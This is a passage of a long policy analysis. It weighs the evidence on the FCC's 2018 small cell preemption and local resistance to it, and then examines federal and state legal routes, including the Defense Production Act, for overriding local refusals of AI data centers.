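The FCC has little evidence that its deadlines led to faster permits, the most direct result they could have had. In its 2025 notice, it asked whether the deadlines were preventing unreasonable delay and whether lawsuits had become less common. It also asked carriers to estimate what each day of delay costs. These questions suggest that the agency had no systematic measurements of its own seven years after the Small Cell Order. In 2018, it wrote that many localities already decided applications faster than the new deadlines required, so the deadlines would have changed nothing in those places.

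The industry's evidence is mostly testimony and individual cases. CTIA told the FCC in September 2025 that carriers still had trouble getting every permit they needed within the deadlines. In a statement that the FCC (2025) published with its notice, a commissioner wrote that carriers "large and small" consistently named state and local delays and restrictions among the biggest barriers they faced. Westling and Stout describe a Verizon application to alter a tower disguised as a pine tree, which waited more than 18 months because of objections to the density of the tower's branches. The case shows how long a review can take, but not how common such delays are, and it ended in December 2017, before the Small Cell Order.

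Cities blame the companies for much of the lost time. The Smart Communities Siting Coalition (2017), a group of local governments, complained to the FCC about applicants who make no good-faith attempt to file a complete application. FCC rules require the local government to list the missing items in detail, which the coalition said slows the process and adds costs for everyone, including the applicant's competitors. In later FCC proceedings, the Minnesota cities and Arlington, Texas, complained about unfinished applications and unused permits.

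Companies reply that some cities stall by declaring applications incomplete. In its 2025 notice, the FCC asked whether officials were sending several rounds of requests, with new demands in later rounds, and how often they waited until just before the deadline to declare an application incomplete. Westling and Stout add that cities could speed up their own work. They cite Honolulu, where online filing and software that screens applications in advance cut one kind of review from about six months to two or three days, though those permits were not for wireless equipment.

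Neenan (2026) reported in *Industry, Local Governments Still Disagree Strongly on Permitting* that neither side had persuaded the other by September 2026, when comments arrived on the FCC's proposed deadlines for cables. Yet this dispute should be easy to resolve. City files normally record when an application arrived, when staff asked for more information, when the company answered and when the city decided. A few hundred such files from a random sample of cities would show how many days each application spent with the city and how many with the company, and whether a second request repeated the first or added to it. A stricter deadline helps if applications sit in city offices, but not if the city is waiting for a company to supply a missing drawing.

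### Rural and less profitable areas

Supporters promised that rural America would benefit most. Gillen (2018) testified to senators on CTIA's behalf that reform would help carriers expand coverage "particularly in rural areas". Some rural officials agreed, including commissioners in Harney County, Oregon, who wrote to the FCC that cheaper and faster deployment across the country would allow more investment in both rural and urban communities.

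CTIA's annual highlights do not separate rural small cells from urban ones, so they can't confirm the promise directly. The Corning prediction combined rural and suburban areas into one figure of 97 percent, so most of that money could have gone to suburbs without making the prediction wrong. Small cells, which cover a few blocks each, are also poorly suited to a county where houses stand a mile apart.

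5G reached most rural residents quickly. CTIA reported that it covered 315 million Americans by the end of 2021, out of about 332 million. Carriers did this mainly by putting low-band equipment, which has the longest range, on macro towers. The 2018 fee limits did not apply to those towers, so this expansion is poor evidence for the theory that cheaper small cells in cities would pay for rural networks. However, section 6409 may have made the tower upgrades easier.

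Rural service also remains worse where it exists. *Ookla* (2026), an August post on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, summarized speed tests of home internet delivered over mobile networks. Rural customers had slower downloads and longer delays than others, even though carriers first intended the service for rural communities with spare network capacity. Distance from a tower would slow rural connections under any rules, so the slower speeds do not prove that the 2018 rules failed.

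In 2020 the FCC established the 5G Fund for Rural America to subsidize service in underserved areas, rather than relying on carriers' savings to fill the remaining gaps. The fund's maximum of $9 billion is nearly four times the private investment that Corning's consultants had predicted for rural and suburban areas together.

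## How cities and residents resisted

Preemption angered many cities and some of their residents, whether or not it sped up building. Cities sued, appealed to Congress, rewrote their design rules, and were sometimes slow to process applications. Residents pressed councils to refuse antennas, often because they feared radiation, which federal law bars councils from considering. This resistance blocked or delayed individual sites, but the 2018 limits survived almost intact.

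### Lawsuits and repeal bills

The League of California Cities successfully opposed the small cell bill that Governor Brown vetoed in 2017. When the FCC adopted similar limits nationwide a year later, the league joined cities, counties and other municipal leagues in one of the lawsuits that the Ninth Circuit decided together in 2020. In *Courtroom Clashes Seek to Elevate City and Citizens’ Rights*, Leary, a lawyer for the league, wrote that 60 days was too short for overburdened local governments and that $270 a year was well below the rent in existing contracts for thousands of small cells.

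The rules took effect in January 2019, nineteen months before the court ruled. Mayors therefore turned to Congress as well, according to Route Fifty's *Mayors Eye Two-Pronged Attack on FCC’s Preemptive 5G Order* (2019). On the day the rules took effect, Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced the *Accelerating Broadband Development by Empowering Local Communities Act of 2019*, which would have given both 2018 orders "no force or effect". By March she claimed the support of more than 125 local governments and 130 public utilities in 47 states, according to ProPublica's *Statements about H.R.530*.

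The cities had supporters in both parties at home, but all 59 of the bill's cosponsors were Democrats, by ProPublica's count. Democrats controlled the House, yet the bill never left its subcommittee. In June 2019 Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a similar bill in the Senate, which Republicans controlled. LegiScan's *Restoring Local Control Over Public Infrastructure Act of 2019* lists nine sponsors, all Democrats, and no action after the bill went to committee.

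Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, proposed a rival bill that would have written many of the FCC's rules into law, according to the Benton Institute's *States contest FCC’s small cell rule, prompting Senate bill*. That bill also failed, so the 2018 limits still rest on the FCC's reading of the 1996 Act.

A change of administration did not help the cities either. Jessica Rosenworcel, who had dissented from the fee limits, led the FCC from 2021 until January 2025, and the limits stayed in force throughout. For more than half of that time the agency's seats were split evenly between the parties. By November 2025 the National League of Cities (2025) and three other associations were asking Congress to reject new bills that they said would replace local expertise with "federal micromanagement".

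### Design rules after the 2020 ruling

The Ninth Circuit upheld most of the FCC's limits but let cities use design standards that call for judgment. The Association of Washington Cities (2020) called the ruling on appearance the decision's "one bright spot". The City of Santa Barbara (2021) adopted new small cell rules before the appeals ended.

Palo Alto, California, took almost five years to use its new freedom to apply subjective design standards. In 2019 its council had banned wireless equipment within 600 feet of schools and said it preferred underground vaults to street poles, according to Palo Alto Online's *City looks to firm up rules for wireless equipment* (2021). The city then adopted objective design standards because the FCC required them. In November 2021 the council began work on bringing back some subjective ones, but the city's Architectural Review Board did not begin holding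 public hearings until mid-2025. By January 2026 the board had considered one project, which it approved with changes to its appearance that residents wanted, according to the City of Palo Alto (2026).

Other cities rewrote their rules to withstand lawsuits. In July 2024 the council of Campbell, California, refused a tower disguised as a tree, and the hearing showed that the city's written findings were weak and that it had trouble meeting the federal deadlines. A year later, staff proposed new rules in the City of Campbell's *Public Hearing to Consider the Adoption of an Interim Ordinance* (2025). The rules rank sites from city property, the most preferred, to historic parcels, the least. In each rank, sites within 200 feet of single-family land count as less desirable.

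Under Campbell's proposal, a company that wants a less preferred site has to show that the more preferred ones are infeasible. The city must grant an exception if its rules would "materially inhibit" service, which is the FCC's test. But the company must supply the evidence, and any exception must be as narrow as possible. The city accepted the federal standard and tried to keep as much control as it allows.

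### Slow and incomplete processing

Some resistance came through the permit process. In 2021 Verizon's lawyer told Palo Alto's council that the city had sent the company five notices that its applications were incomplete, and that no site had gone up in two years.

The city gave the FCC a very different account in 2026. It reported more than 750 telecommunications permits in five years, with an average review of 91 days overall and 41 days in 2025. But those figures include projects that the FCC's rules do not cover, and the review times include delays caused by applicants. AT&T and the cable company Comcast received 714 of the permits, which leaves only about 40 for ten other companies. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how long a contested small cell takes to review.

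California made stalling much less useful in October 2021, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that treats a wireless application as granted if a city misses the deadline.

### How health fears became arguments about looks

The 1996 Act bars local governments from rejecting an antenna over its radio emissions if it meets federal limits, so residents who feared the emissions soon learned to give other reasons. In AARP's *Cell Towers?* (2010), a woman in Altadena, California, whose group had defeated a tower on church property, said "we couldn't talk about health, so we won on aesthetics".

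Lawyers and campaigners learned to choose objections that the 1996 Act allowed. Andrew Campanelli, who represents residents in tower disputes, told a New York planning board in 2019 that refusing an application was not enough and that it was equally important for the board's reason not to violate the Act, according to Inside Towers' *Town Resident’s Attorney Comes Out Firing in Opposition to Tower*. He argued about the towers' appearance, their effect on nearby home prices and whether Verizon needed to build them. *Local Regulations*, a guide for opponents of cell towers, advises residents that they cannot object on health grounds but can still object on grounds of land use, appearance and public safety.

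Opponents also turned to procedural demands. Campanelli urged the council in Rockland, Maine, to make companies prove that a tower would fill a dead zone in the immediate area, according to Inside Towers' *Rockland Considers Hiring Lawyer to Toughen Cell Tower Laws*. In Greenfield, where AT&T wanted a 170-foot tower, he attacked the company's coverage maps and told the board to demand measurements taken on a drive through the city, according to Wireless Estimator's *This map proves absolutely nothing*. Such demands suit the older significant gap test, but a board that relies on them may lose under the FCC's test.

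The argument about home prices is the hardest of these to judge. Campanelli cited local brokers who expected a nearby tower to cut a home's value by 30 percent. The tower company's lawyer answered with 15 studies by a certified appraiser that found no decline. *Community Meeting Slides & Script*, a campaign document, cites a survey in which 94 percent of people said a nearby antenna would affect their interest in a property or the price they would pay. Survey answers are weaker evidence than sale prices. But if enough buyers fear emissions, prices could fall even if the antenna is harmless, and the board would then be hearing the health objection as an objection about price.

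Carriers look for signs that a city refused an antenna because of health fears, since proof of that gives them a strong case against the refusal. In an industry podcast, *A Valuable Discussion About Property Values*, Moylan and Reing (2017) asked whether complaints about home values might be "just a proxy" for health fears. Few councils admit to this motive as openly as the one in Mill Valley, California. According to RCR Wireless, it blocked 5G antennas in residential areas with an emergency ordinance that cited cancer, although no company had applied to build one there.

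The federal ban kept health out of the written decisions, but residents still worried about it. Hearings covered paint colors and fake branches while their health concerns went unanswered. In 2021 a federal court faulted the FCC's defense of its emissions limits, but it accepted the agency's explanation on cancer, and the limits stayed in force. A Palo Alto campaigner still called the ruling "a turning point".

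### The NATOA survey

*Stretched Thin and Feeling the Squeeze* (2021) is the main attempt to measure the burden on local governments. It is a report by the National Association of Telecommunications Officers and Advisors (NATOA), which represents local governments in telecommunications policy. NATOA surveyed 48 local governments with populations from under 5,000 to over 500,000. The Communications Workers of America, a union, helped with the report.

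| What the local governments reported | Share of the 48 |
|---|---|
| Preemption raised staffing costs | 54% |
| Preemption raised spending on consultants | 50% |
| Preemption raised the cost of preparing streets and poles for installation | 38% |
| Preemption reduced revenue | 40% |
| Deadlines had negative effects | 44% |
| Companies filed incomplete applications at least once | 79% |
| Companies installed equipment without a permit at least once | 44% |
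| Residents complained about radio emissions | 71% |

These figures are weak evidence about local governments in general. NATOA did not explain how it chose the 48 or how many others declined to answer, and those with complaints had the most reason to reply. Both organizations opposed the FCC's policy. The union had criticized the draft order in 2018 as federal overreach, according to Speed Matters' *Rep. Eshoo introduces legislation to restore local control over small cells*, on the union's own site. The published breakdown by community size also implies that about 60 percent had higher staffing costs, not 54 percent.

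The survey also counts how many governments had higher costs, not how much they paid. The FCC's order lets a city recover reasonable costs that it can document, so a city that adds staff won't necessarily lose money. NATOA replied that legal costs may not be recoverable, and it named nine local governments that had faced lawsuits over small cells or fees.

The individual accounts are more convincing. One West Coast city said it neglected other work to meet the small cell deadlines. Before the order, San José had negotiated agreements in which carriers paid into a $24 million fund for devices, internet access and training for poorer households. NATOA said the order now prevents such deals, and 35 percent of those surveyed said they would be pursuing projects to widen internet access without preemption.

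### Users who were not at the hearing

Supporters of preemption argue that local hearings favor the people who live closest to an antenna, because those who would use it are scattered and many do not know about the hearing. In the 2019 New York dispute, Campanelli spoke for 40 residents, while the tower company's lawyer said that 788 people lived in the coverage gap. Drivers who lost calls on Interstate 80 in White Deer Township had no vote there.

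Westling and Stout add that rules on appearance can lock a site into old technology. Many 5G antennas give off more heat than 4G ones and need more room, so they may not fit inside an existing cover. In a Colorado case, T-Mobile was refused permission to widen a cover from 18 inches to 38. The refusal spared neighbors a somewhat thicker pole but denied the upgrade to every customer in range. Crenshaw (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, listed public safety and health among the benefits of faster permits.

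This argument is strong for a tower that would bring service to a stretch of highway. It is weaker for most small cells, because they add capacity where people can already make calls, so each absent user loses less without them. Users who live in the town can also vote for its council. Preemption gives absent users no direct say and leaves carriers to represent them, and carriers build where they expect to make money. Leary complained that carriers rarely put poorer neighborhoods first, and San José bargained for its fund on behalf of people the market served badly.

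*Easing Tower Placement*, a 2025 post on the consultant-written blog POTs and PANs, observed that some communities demand better cell service while fighting the towers that would provide it.

### What the resistance changed

Residents won some local fights. In West Covina, California, the planning commission approved five small cells, but residents appealed and the council refused all five, according to Inside Towers' *Council Denies Crown Castle Small Cells*. DanvilleSanRamon reported that the council in Danville, California, rejected a Verizon small cell against its staff's advice, and that the mayor said, "We’ve been in lawsuits before." But carriers could usually use other poles or existing towers, and their 5G networks reached most of the country by the end of 2021.

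Small cells do not seem to have decided any election. In Montgomery County, Maryland, the residents' group Montgomery Clear Vistas (2022) drew up a pledge on wireless zoning for candidates in the 2022 council primary. Napa, California, planned an advisory vote on small cells for March 2020, but its council dropped it, according to Government Technology's *Northern California City Nixes Advisory Vote on Future of 5G*. By contrast, four council members in Festus, Missouri, lost their seats in April 2026 after supporting a single data center, according to KCUR (2026).

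Size is probably one reason for the difference. A small cell bothers the few households that can see it, and once it is up they have little left to campaign for. The conflict over street poles also faded partly because carriers applied to install fewer antennas. Phoenix issued more than 100 small cell permits a year for over five years, then received fewer than 20 applications in the next two and a half years, according to joint comments that the United States Conference of Mayors (2025) and three other associations sent to the FCC.

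Opposition revived when the FCC proposed to go further in September 2025. The agency received more than 3,000 filings, according to Wireless Estimator's *FCC's 'Build America' proposal draws widespread opposition as comments top 3,000*. The trade publication reviewed over 200 of them and found that most opposed the plan. Many came from individuals who again raised concerns about health and home values, and some wrongly believed that companies could put towers anywhere. Palo Alto joined a coalition of twenty municipalities, three counties and several other bodies from eight states and the District of Columbia.

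The local governments' comments focused on who should control public property. In their joint filing, the associations said that states with preemption laws had not built faster than others, but they gave no figures to support this. They also accused the FCC of relying on a handful of anecdotes from an industry that deals with about 90,000 local governments. POTs and PANs inferred from the scarcity of successful lawsuits that few local rules are unlawful. That inference is shaky, since T-Mobile's case against Roswell has lasted sixteen years and many companies would rather move a site than sue.

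Cities also objected when the FCC proposed limits on local rules for buried and overhead cables in June 2026, although such cables raise no fear of radiation. The League of Minnesota Cities' *LMC Files Comments on FCC Proposal To Change Local Wireline Deployment Rules* (2026) asked the agency to judge disputes one at a time instead of imposing broad federal rules. Residents' interest in small cells rose and fell with the number of antennas on their streets, but city governments have kept defending their control of the streets whatever a company wants to install.

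## Federal powers to override local refusal of data centers

No federal statute limits local zoning of data centers the way section 332(c)(7) limits local zoning of antennas. Under federal statutes, a county can leave a data center application undecided for years, refuse it without written reasons, or stop accepting applications. The main legal limits on the county are state law and the Constitution's general protections for property owners.

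*Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito 2026) traces zoning to the police power, the general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. States have that power but the federal government does not, so federal officials who want to override a local refusal need more specific authority, usually a statute that Congress passed under its power to regulate interstate commerce.

### The July 2025 permitting order

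President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. For "qualifying projects", it directs federal agencies to arrange loans, grants and tax incentives, shorten environmental reviews, speed up pollution and wetland permits, and offer sites on federal land. These projects include those that add more than 100 megawatts of demand and those whose sponsors commit at least $500 million.

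The order does not address state or local zoning. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, concluded that a project meeting every federal requirement could still face serious state and local obstacles. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to sue a county.

An AI data center as large as the 250-megawatt one planned in Trenton, Ohio, would easily qualify for federal help. Its developer might get a federal loan and a faster wetland permit, but the voters' ban would still apply. The law firm Snell & Wilmer estimates in *Building in Arizona's Data Center Boom* that the shorter environmental reviews could save 12 to 18 months. But federal review applies only where a federal agency has a substantial role in a project, and many data centers on private land never needed it.

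### A new statute and *Murphy v. NCAA*

Congress could pass a law for data centers like the one it passed for antennas in 1996. Data centers sell computing across state lines, so courts would very probably accept that Congress has the power to do this. The law could not give orders to states, or to cities, which count as part of their states for this purpose.

The leading case, *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), concerned sports betting. In 1992 Congress barred most states from authorizing it. New Jersey later decided to allow it, and the sports leagues sued. The Supreme Court struck down the 1992 law, holding that Congress cannot forbid a state legislature to pass a law, just as it cannot order the legislature to pass one.

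This does not invalidate every preemption statute, though many are worded as commands to states. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch, summarizes how the Court drew the line. A valid preemption law gives rights to private parties or restricts what they may do, and a state law that conflicts with it gives way. For example, Congress barred states from setting their own differing requirements for medical devices, which in practice gives manufacturers a right to sell devices subject only to federal rules. The betting provision only told states what they could not authorize, without giving private parties any rights or restricting what they could do.

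If Congress wrote, "Every county shall amend its zoning code to permit data centers in industrial districts," a court would strike it down as an order to county councils. Congress could get a similar result by writing, "Any person may build a data center that meets the following federal standards, and no local requirement that prevents this is enforceable." A council could leave its code as it is, but the developer would have a defense if the county tried to enforce it.

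Deadlines need more care, because "the county shall decide within 120 days" sounds like an instruction to planning staff. The Ninth Circuit upheld the small cell deadlines against that objection. It would still be safer to treat an application as approved if the county misses the deadline, because that requires nothing of local officials. Congress could also let each state choose between applying federal standards itself and leaving the decision to a federal agency. The Supreme Court approved that arrangement for strip mining in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981).

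So the Constitution would not prevent a well-drafted statute, but it is harder to choose a test for when federal law should override a local refusal. The wireless law preempts local rules that prevent companies from providing service, and a town without a cell site may have no signal. People can use cloud computing just as easily without a data center in their town, so almost no single refusal would amount to an effective prohibition.

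Congress could instead copy only the procedural rules, such as deadlines, written reasons for refusals and a ban on moratoria. A county could then still refuse a project because of noise or water use if it had evidence. To go further, Congress would need federal standards to replace the local ones. For antennas, it could rely on the FCC's existing limits on radio emissions, but there is no comparable federal limit on noise from data center cooling fans.

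Winning votes in Congress for a federal override would be harder than drafting one. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws as part of a budget bill. The advocacy group Center for American Progress Action reports that the ban would also have covered laws restricting or taxing AI data centers. The National Conference of State Legislatures warned that it would undermine states' authority over data center permits. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1 that July, and a later attempt to put similar language in the annual defense bill also failed, according to Food & Water Watch's *Trump’s Latest Attack on Communities Facing Data Centers*.

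Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against data centers, treats the 99-to-1 vote as a victory for its campaign. The vote is weak evidence of senators' views on siting alone, because much of the opposition was about AI rules such as protections for children. But data centers have become much less popular since then. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee was warning in a private memo that opposition to data centers was hurting Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.

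### Stretching communications and energy law

An agency could try to get the same result from an existing statute, most obviously section 253 of the Telecommunications Act, which bars local rules that effectively prohibit telecommunications service. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr has said that states and cities may regulate some AI services too heavily and that the FCC might use section 253 against them. WilmerHale notes that he has also described the law as prohibiting local rules that block "infrastructure builds".

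Most data centers are hard to fit within the Act's definition of a telecommunications service, which transmits a customer's information without changing it. They store, process and transform information, which fits the Act's separate definition of an "information service". WilmerHale's lawyers see a better case for "carrier hotels", buildings where networks connect and exchange traffic. A city that banned those could well be interfering with telecommunications.

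A campus that trains AI models would be a much harder case for preemption. Its owner could argue that the site also carries some traffic, but a city could reply that customers can still get every telecommunications service they had before. A court would now decide that question without deferring to the FCC, which would be asking it to apply a law about phone companies to data centers.

Energy law offers even less basis for overriding a local refusal. The Federal Power Act gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over wholesale electricity sales and leaves local siting and retail rates to the states. In *Hughes v. Talen Energy* (2016), the Supreme Court struck down a state program that paid a power producer more than the price set in a federally supervised auction. WilmerHale suggests that a state data center law might fail in the same way if it reshaped a wholesale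 market.

Data centers affect those markets. PJM runs the grid and power market in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Its independent monitor estimated, Sofi reports, that an auction that raised $16.4 billion would have raised about $6.5 billion less without existing and forecast data centers. But a county that refuses a data center changes only how much electricity people want to buy, as it would if it refused a steel mill, whereas the state in *Hughes* replaced a federally approved price with its own. FERC also has some authority over how large users connect to the grid, but a connection is no use to a developer who isn't allowed to build.

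### Federal land

The federal government can avoid local zoning by offering its own land, because cities and counties generally cannot zone federal use of federal property. The July 2025 order directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites, and lets the Defense Department lease land on military bases through competitive bidding. Earlier, in April 2025, the Energy Department asked companies for ideas on using its sites, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

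A private company that leases federal land is still subject to some local rules. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require a permit from a company mining in a national forest. The justices assumed that the state could not decide how the land was used, but held that it could regulate environmental damage. A data center on a federal site might therefore avoid a county's zoning vote but still have to meet state limits on water use and generator exhaust.

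Geography limits this option more than law does. The federal government owns more than a third of Arizona but only about 1 percent of Ohio. A suitable site needs power, water and fiber, and the lines that bring them usually cross land that isn't federal. An agency could buy or condemn private land in a better place, but only for a purpose Congress has authorized and funded. This option can get data centers built somewhere, but it leaves a local ban like Trenton's in force.

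### The Defense Production Act

The most aggressive theory relies on the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which Congress modeled on its World War II laws for directing industry. The president can require companies to perform defense contracts ahead of others and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defense or increase energy supplies. Companies that comply are not liable for "damages or penalties" that result. The act does not require a declared emergency.

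The Office of Legal Counsel concluded on March 3, 2026 that such an order can override state law, either by naming the laws it displaces or by requiring something state law forbids. It reasoned that if the president can order a company to do something, a state cannot forbid it. It also read the protection from liability as an express preemption provision. It cited two federal trial courts that had held that the DPA displaced state law in cases about meat plants, which the government wanted to keep open during the pandemic.

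#### The Sable pipeline

The administration tried this theory on a California oil pipeline that had been closed since a 2015 spill. On March 13 Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered its owner, Sable Offshore, to resume moving oil, and by May the pipeline was carrying about 30,000 barrels a day, according to the Justice Department (2026). Two federal judges in the same California district have since ruled on related disputes.

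The first ruling is closer to a data center dispute because it concerned a county's refusal. Santa Barbara County denied permits for the pipeline system, and Sable sued. *County Permit Denial Did Not Violate Sable's Rights, Judge Rules* (Green, 2026) reports that Judge Dolly Gee sided with the county. She found that Sable could not claim the permit denials kept it from complying with the order, because it had not identified any contracts that would have to give way to the ones the order favored. She did not decide whether the DPA can override local permits, and Sable may try again.

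In August Judge Stephen Wilson refused California's request to block the pipeline order, holding that the DPA "implicitly provides authority to preempt state law". California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, with both sides' main briefs due by mid-October. *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* (Goldberg 2026) reports that lawyers could not recall a federal appeals court ever ruling on this use of the DPA. Patrick Jacobi, a former Justice Department lawyer, said no court had read the statute as broadly as Wilson did. James Coleman, an energy law professor, thought the appeal could go either way.

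Wilson still fined Sable $1.45 million for restarting parts of the system without state approval, in breach of a federal consent decree, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge backs federal authority over Sable pipeline but fines company $1.45M* (2026).

#### Applying the act to a data center

The DPA's definitions are broad enough to make a data center order plausible. "Facilities" covers all types of buildings, and "services" covers their construction. Alex Hastings, a government contracts lawyer, told Goldberg that Wilson's ruling could encourage similar orders for new energy projects as well as stalled ones. The government could argue that the military needs AI computing as much as it needs oil.

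A data center would still be a harder case than Sable's pipeline, which already existed when the government ordered the company to use it. An order to build a new campus on a field is much further from the ordinary meaning of "allocate". The Office of Legal Counsel also accepts that a hypothetical conflict between an order and a state law is not enough to override the law. If the president ordered a company to supply 250 megawatts of computing to the Pentagon, Trenton's ban would not conflict with the order, because the company could build elsewhere. The order would have to name the Trenton site, and the government would have to explain why national defense requires that site.

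The protection from "damages or penalties" would help a company that the city tried to fine, but it is less clear that it would help one that lacks a required permit. A lender would also worry that, during the decades a data center can run, a later president could withdraw the order and leave the building without zoning approval.

The president's power to issue these orders also expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that Congress extended the act in December 2025 only until September 30, 2026. A few sections, including the protection from liability, do not expire, but any order issued after September 30 would require another extension. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend the expiring powers for five years.

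Other recent uses of the DPA would not override a local refusal. In April 2026 Trump found that grid equipment and large energy projects were essential to national defense. Squire Patton Boggs' *President Trump Invokes DPA Title III For Fossil Fuel And Grid Expansion* (2026) notes that he relied on Title III, which lets the government make loans and purchases to expand production. Fernandez's *Trump expands federal power over energy production as Sable pipeline fight continues* (2026) reports that in September he widened the Interior Department's authority under the act, but over energy projects rather than data centers.

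Declaring an emergency also does not create a general power to override local law. Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025 and told agencies to use whatever lawful emergency powers they had. A court would still ask which statute supplied the power. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it.

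### Federal money and the December 2025 order

The federal government could also offer states money on condition that they limit local refusals. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, but its coverage of data centers varies by section. The order directed his staff to draft a federal law preempting state AI laws and exempted state data center laws from that draft, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. The draft may still include permitting reforms that apply generally.

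Another part of the order directs agencies to identify funds they could withhold from states with "onerous" AI laws. It has no exemption for data centers, though the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said one would have been an "easy inclusion". A zoning ban is not obviously an "AI law", since it regulates a building regardless of what the computers inside are doing. But without an exemption, agencies could argue that it is one.

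Congress can attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly, they relate to the purpose of the money, and the sum is not so large that states have no real choice. An agency cannot add conditions that Congress did not authorize, so a state that lost money over a county's zoning would have a strong case.

Conditions on money would also put pressure on the wrong government, because most grants of this kind go to states, while a city or county usually refuses the data center. A governor who wanted the money would have to persuade the legislature to override its own cities. The Senate rejected a version of this bargain in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI regulation, which sponsors had by then turned into a condition on federal broadband money.

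### Suits against bans

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred a rule, called the dormant Commerce Clause, that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it too heavily. The Washington Examiner op-ed *States shouldn’t reap AI benefits without bearing costs* uses this rule to argue against state limits on AI infrastructure. It cites Arizona's ban on passenger trains of more than 14 cars, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1945 because the disruption to national rail traffic outweighed the safety benefit.

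The comparison is limited because a train from Los Angeles to New Orleans has to cross Arizona, while a company refused in one county can build a data center in another. A county ban also usually doesn't discriminate against out-of-state developers, so a challenger would have to show that the ban's burden on the national economy clearly exceeds its local benefit. WilmerHale's lawyers expect this to be difficult and to depend heavily on the facts. Hundreds of county bans could together impose a large burden, but a judge would normally consider only one.

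Courts have also become less receptive to such claims. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. The Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* describes the December 2025 order behind the task force as at odds with how the doctrine has developed.

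WilmerHale lists several other claims, most of which depend on unusual facts. A developer might argue that a ban restricts speech, because people use data centers to communicate, or that a new rule takes the value of a data center already in operation. A ban aimed at foreign owners could interfere with federal control of foreign relations.

Developers may do better in state court with ordinary procedural claims. Bommarito examined 348 moratoria on data centers and on solar, wind and battery projects. He found that 59 percent did not define the use they were pausing, and fewer than one in four contained the findings that courts expect. A developer who wins on such a defect gains some time, but the county can usually adopt a better-written moratorium.

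### Does the president already have the tools?

On November 10, 2026, a week after voters approved most of the local restrictions on their ballots, Overcash (2026) argued in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that Trump already has the legal tools to override state data center moratoria and only needs to use them quickly. In *San Diego cities push back on data centers as Trump insists*, Goldwasser (2026) reported that a political science professor in San Diego County, where cities have adopted bans, also said local action could go only so far.

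Overcash is right if the aim is to get more data centers built. The president can offer federal land, arrange loans and speed up federal permits without county approval. Federal authority is much weaker when a company wants to build on private land and a state or city has refused. The July 2025 order doesn't apply to local zoning, Section 253 probably covers only a few specialized buildings, and Commerce Clause suits would be slow and likely to fail.

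The remaining federal power is the Defense Production Act. If California wins its appeal, a data center order under the act would be very hard to defend in the western states, and courts elsewhere could follow the appellate opinion. If the government wins, the president could use the act for individual projects that he could defend as necessary to national security. It would still not cancel a statewide moratorium for everyone. Coleman sees broad use of the act as one useful option but not a complete solution, and he expects that states would keep their permitting powers under federal laws such as the Clean Water Act.

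The president would also have to want a confrontation with a local community. Nine weeks before the midterm elections, Trump warned communities that they would end up "backwards and poor" if they turned data centers away. Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) described him as charging into a dispute that other Republicans were trying to escape. Naming a particular town in a defense order would do those Republicans more political harm than a social media post.

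### Bills to protect local refusals

Some House Republicans have proposed laws to strengthen local control. Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania introduced H.R. 9262, the *Local Control Protection Act*, on June 11, 2026. It would restrict companies' ability to sue local governments that reject data centers, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash*. Developers would also have to sign a binding agreement on benefits for the community or lose federal tax incentives.

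The limit on lawsuits takes the opposite approach to the 1996 wireless law, which gives refused applicants a quick route to court. If the limit covered claims like the one Prologis has brought against Trenton, Congress would be overriding Ohio's protection for property owners to preserve local control.

Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan introduced the *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (H.R. 10119) in the U.S. House of Representatives in August 2026. Under its one operative sentence, the head of a federal agency could not "override, bypass, or displace" state or local zoning and permitting of data centers on non-federal land. Nor could an agency make federal funds for those data centers depend on a state or city giving up that authority.

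Because the bill would apply despite any other law, it would stop the Energy Secretary from issuing a data center version of the Sable order. But it restricts agency heads, and the president is not one, so he might sign a Defense Production Act order himself. Its funding clause covers only funds for data centers, so an agency could still threaten a state's broadband grants. Developers could keep suing, and state legislatures could keep overriding their own cities.

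Opponents of data centers want Congress to do more. In *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach*, the AI Now Institute asks Congress to use its control of federal spending to oversee any Commerce Department investment under the July 2025 order. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed halting new data centers nationwide until Congress passes AI safeguards.

Both House bills went to committee, and Axios said any of the recent data center bills had a slim chance of passing. The November elections left little time to change that. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

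## State governments: overriding local opposition or joining it

State legislatures overrode many city rules on small cells, passing about 28 laws between 2014 and 2019. A company whose data center a county has refused might hope for the same help, since a state has more power over its counties than Congress does. A few legislatures have considered providing it, but most state action in 2026 went against developers, and some governors began holding up projects that towns wanted.

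### Attempts to limit local control

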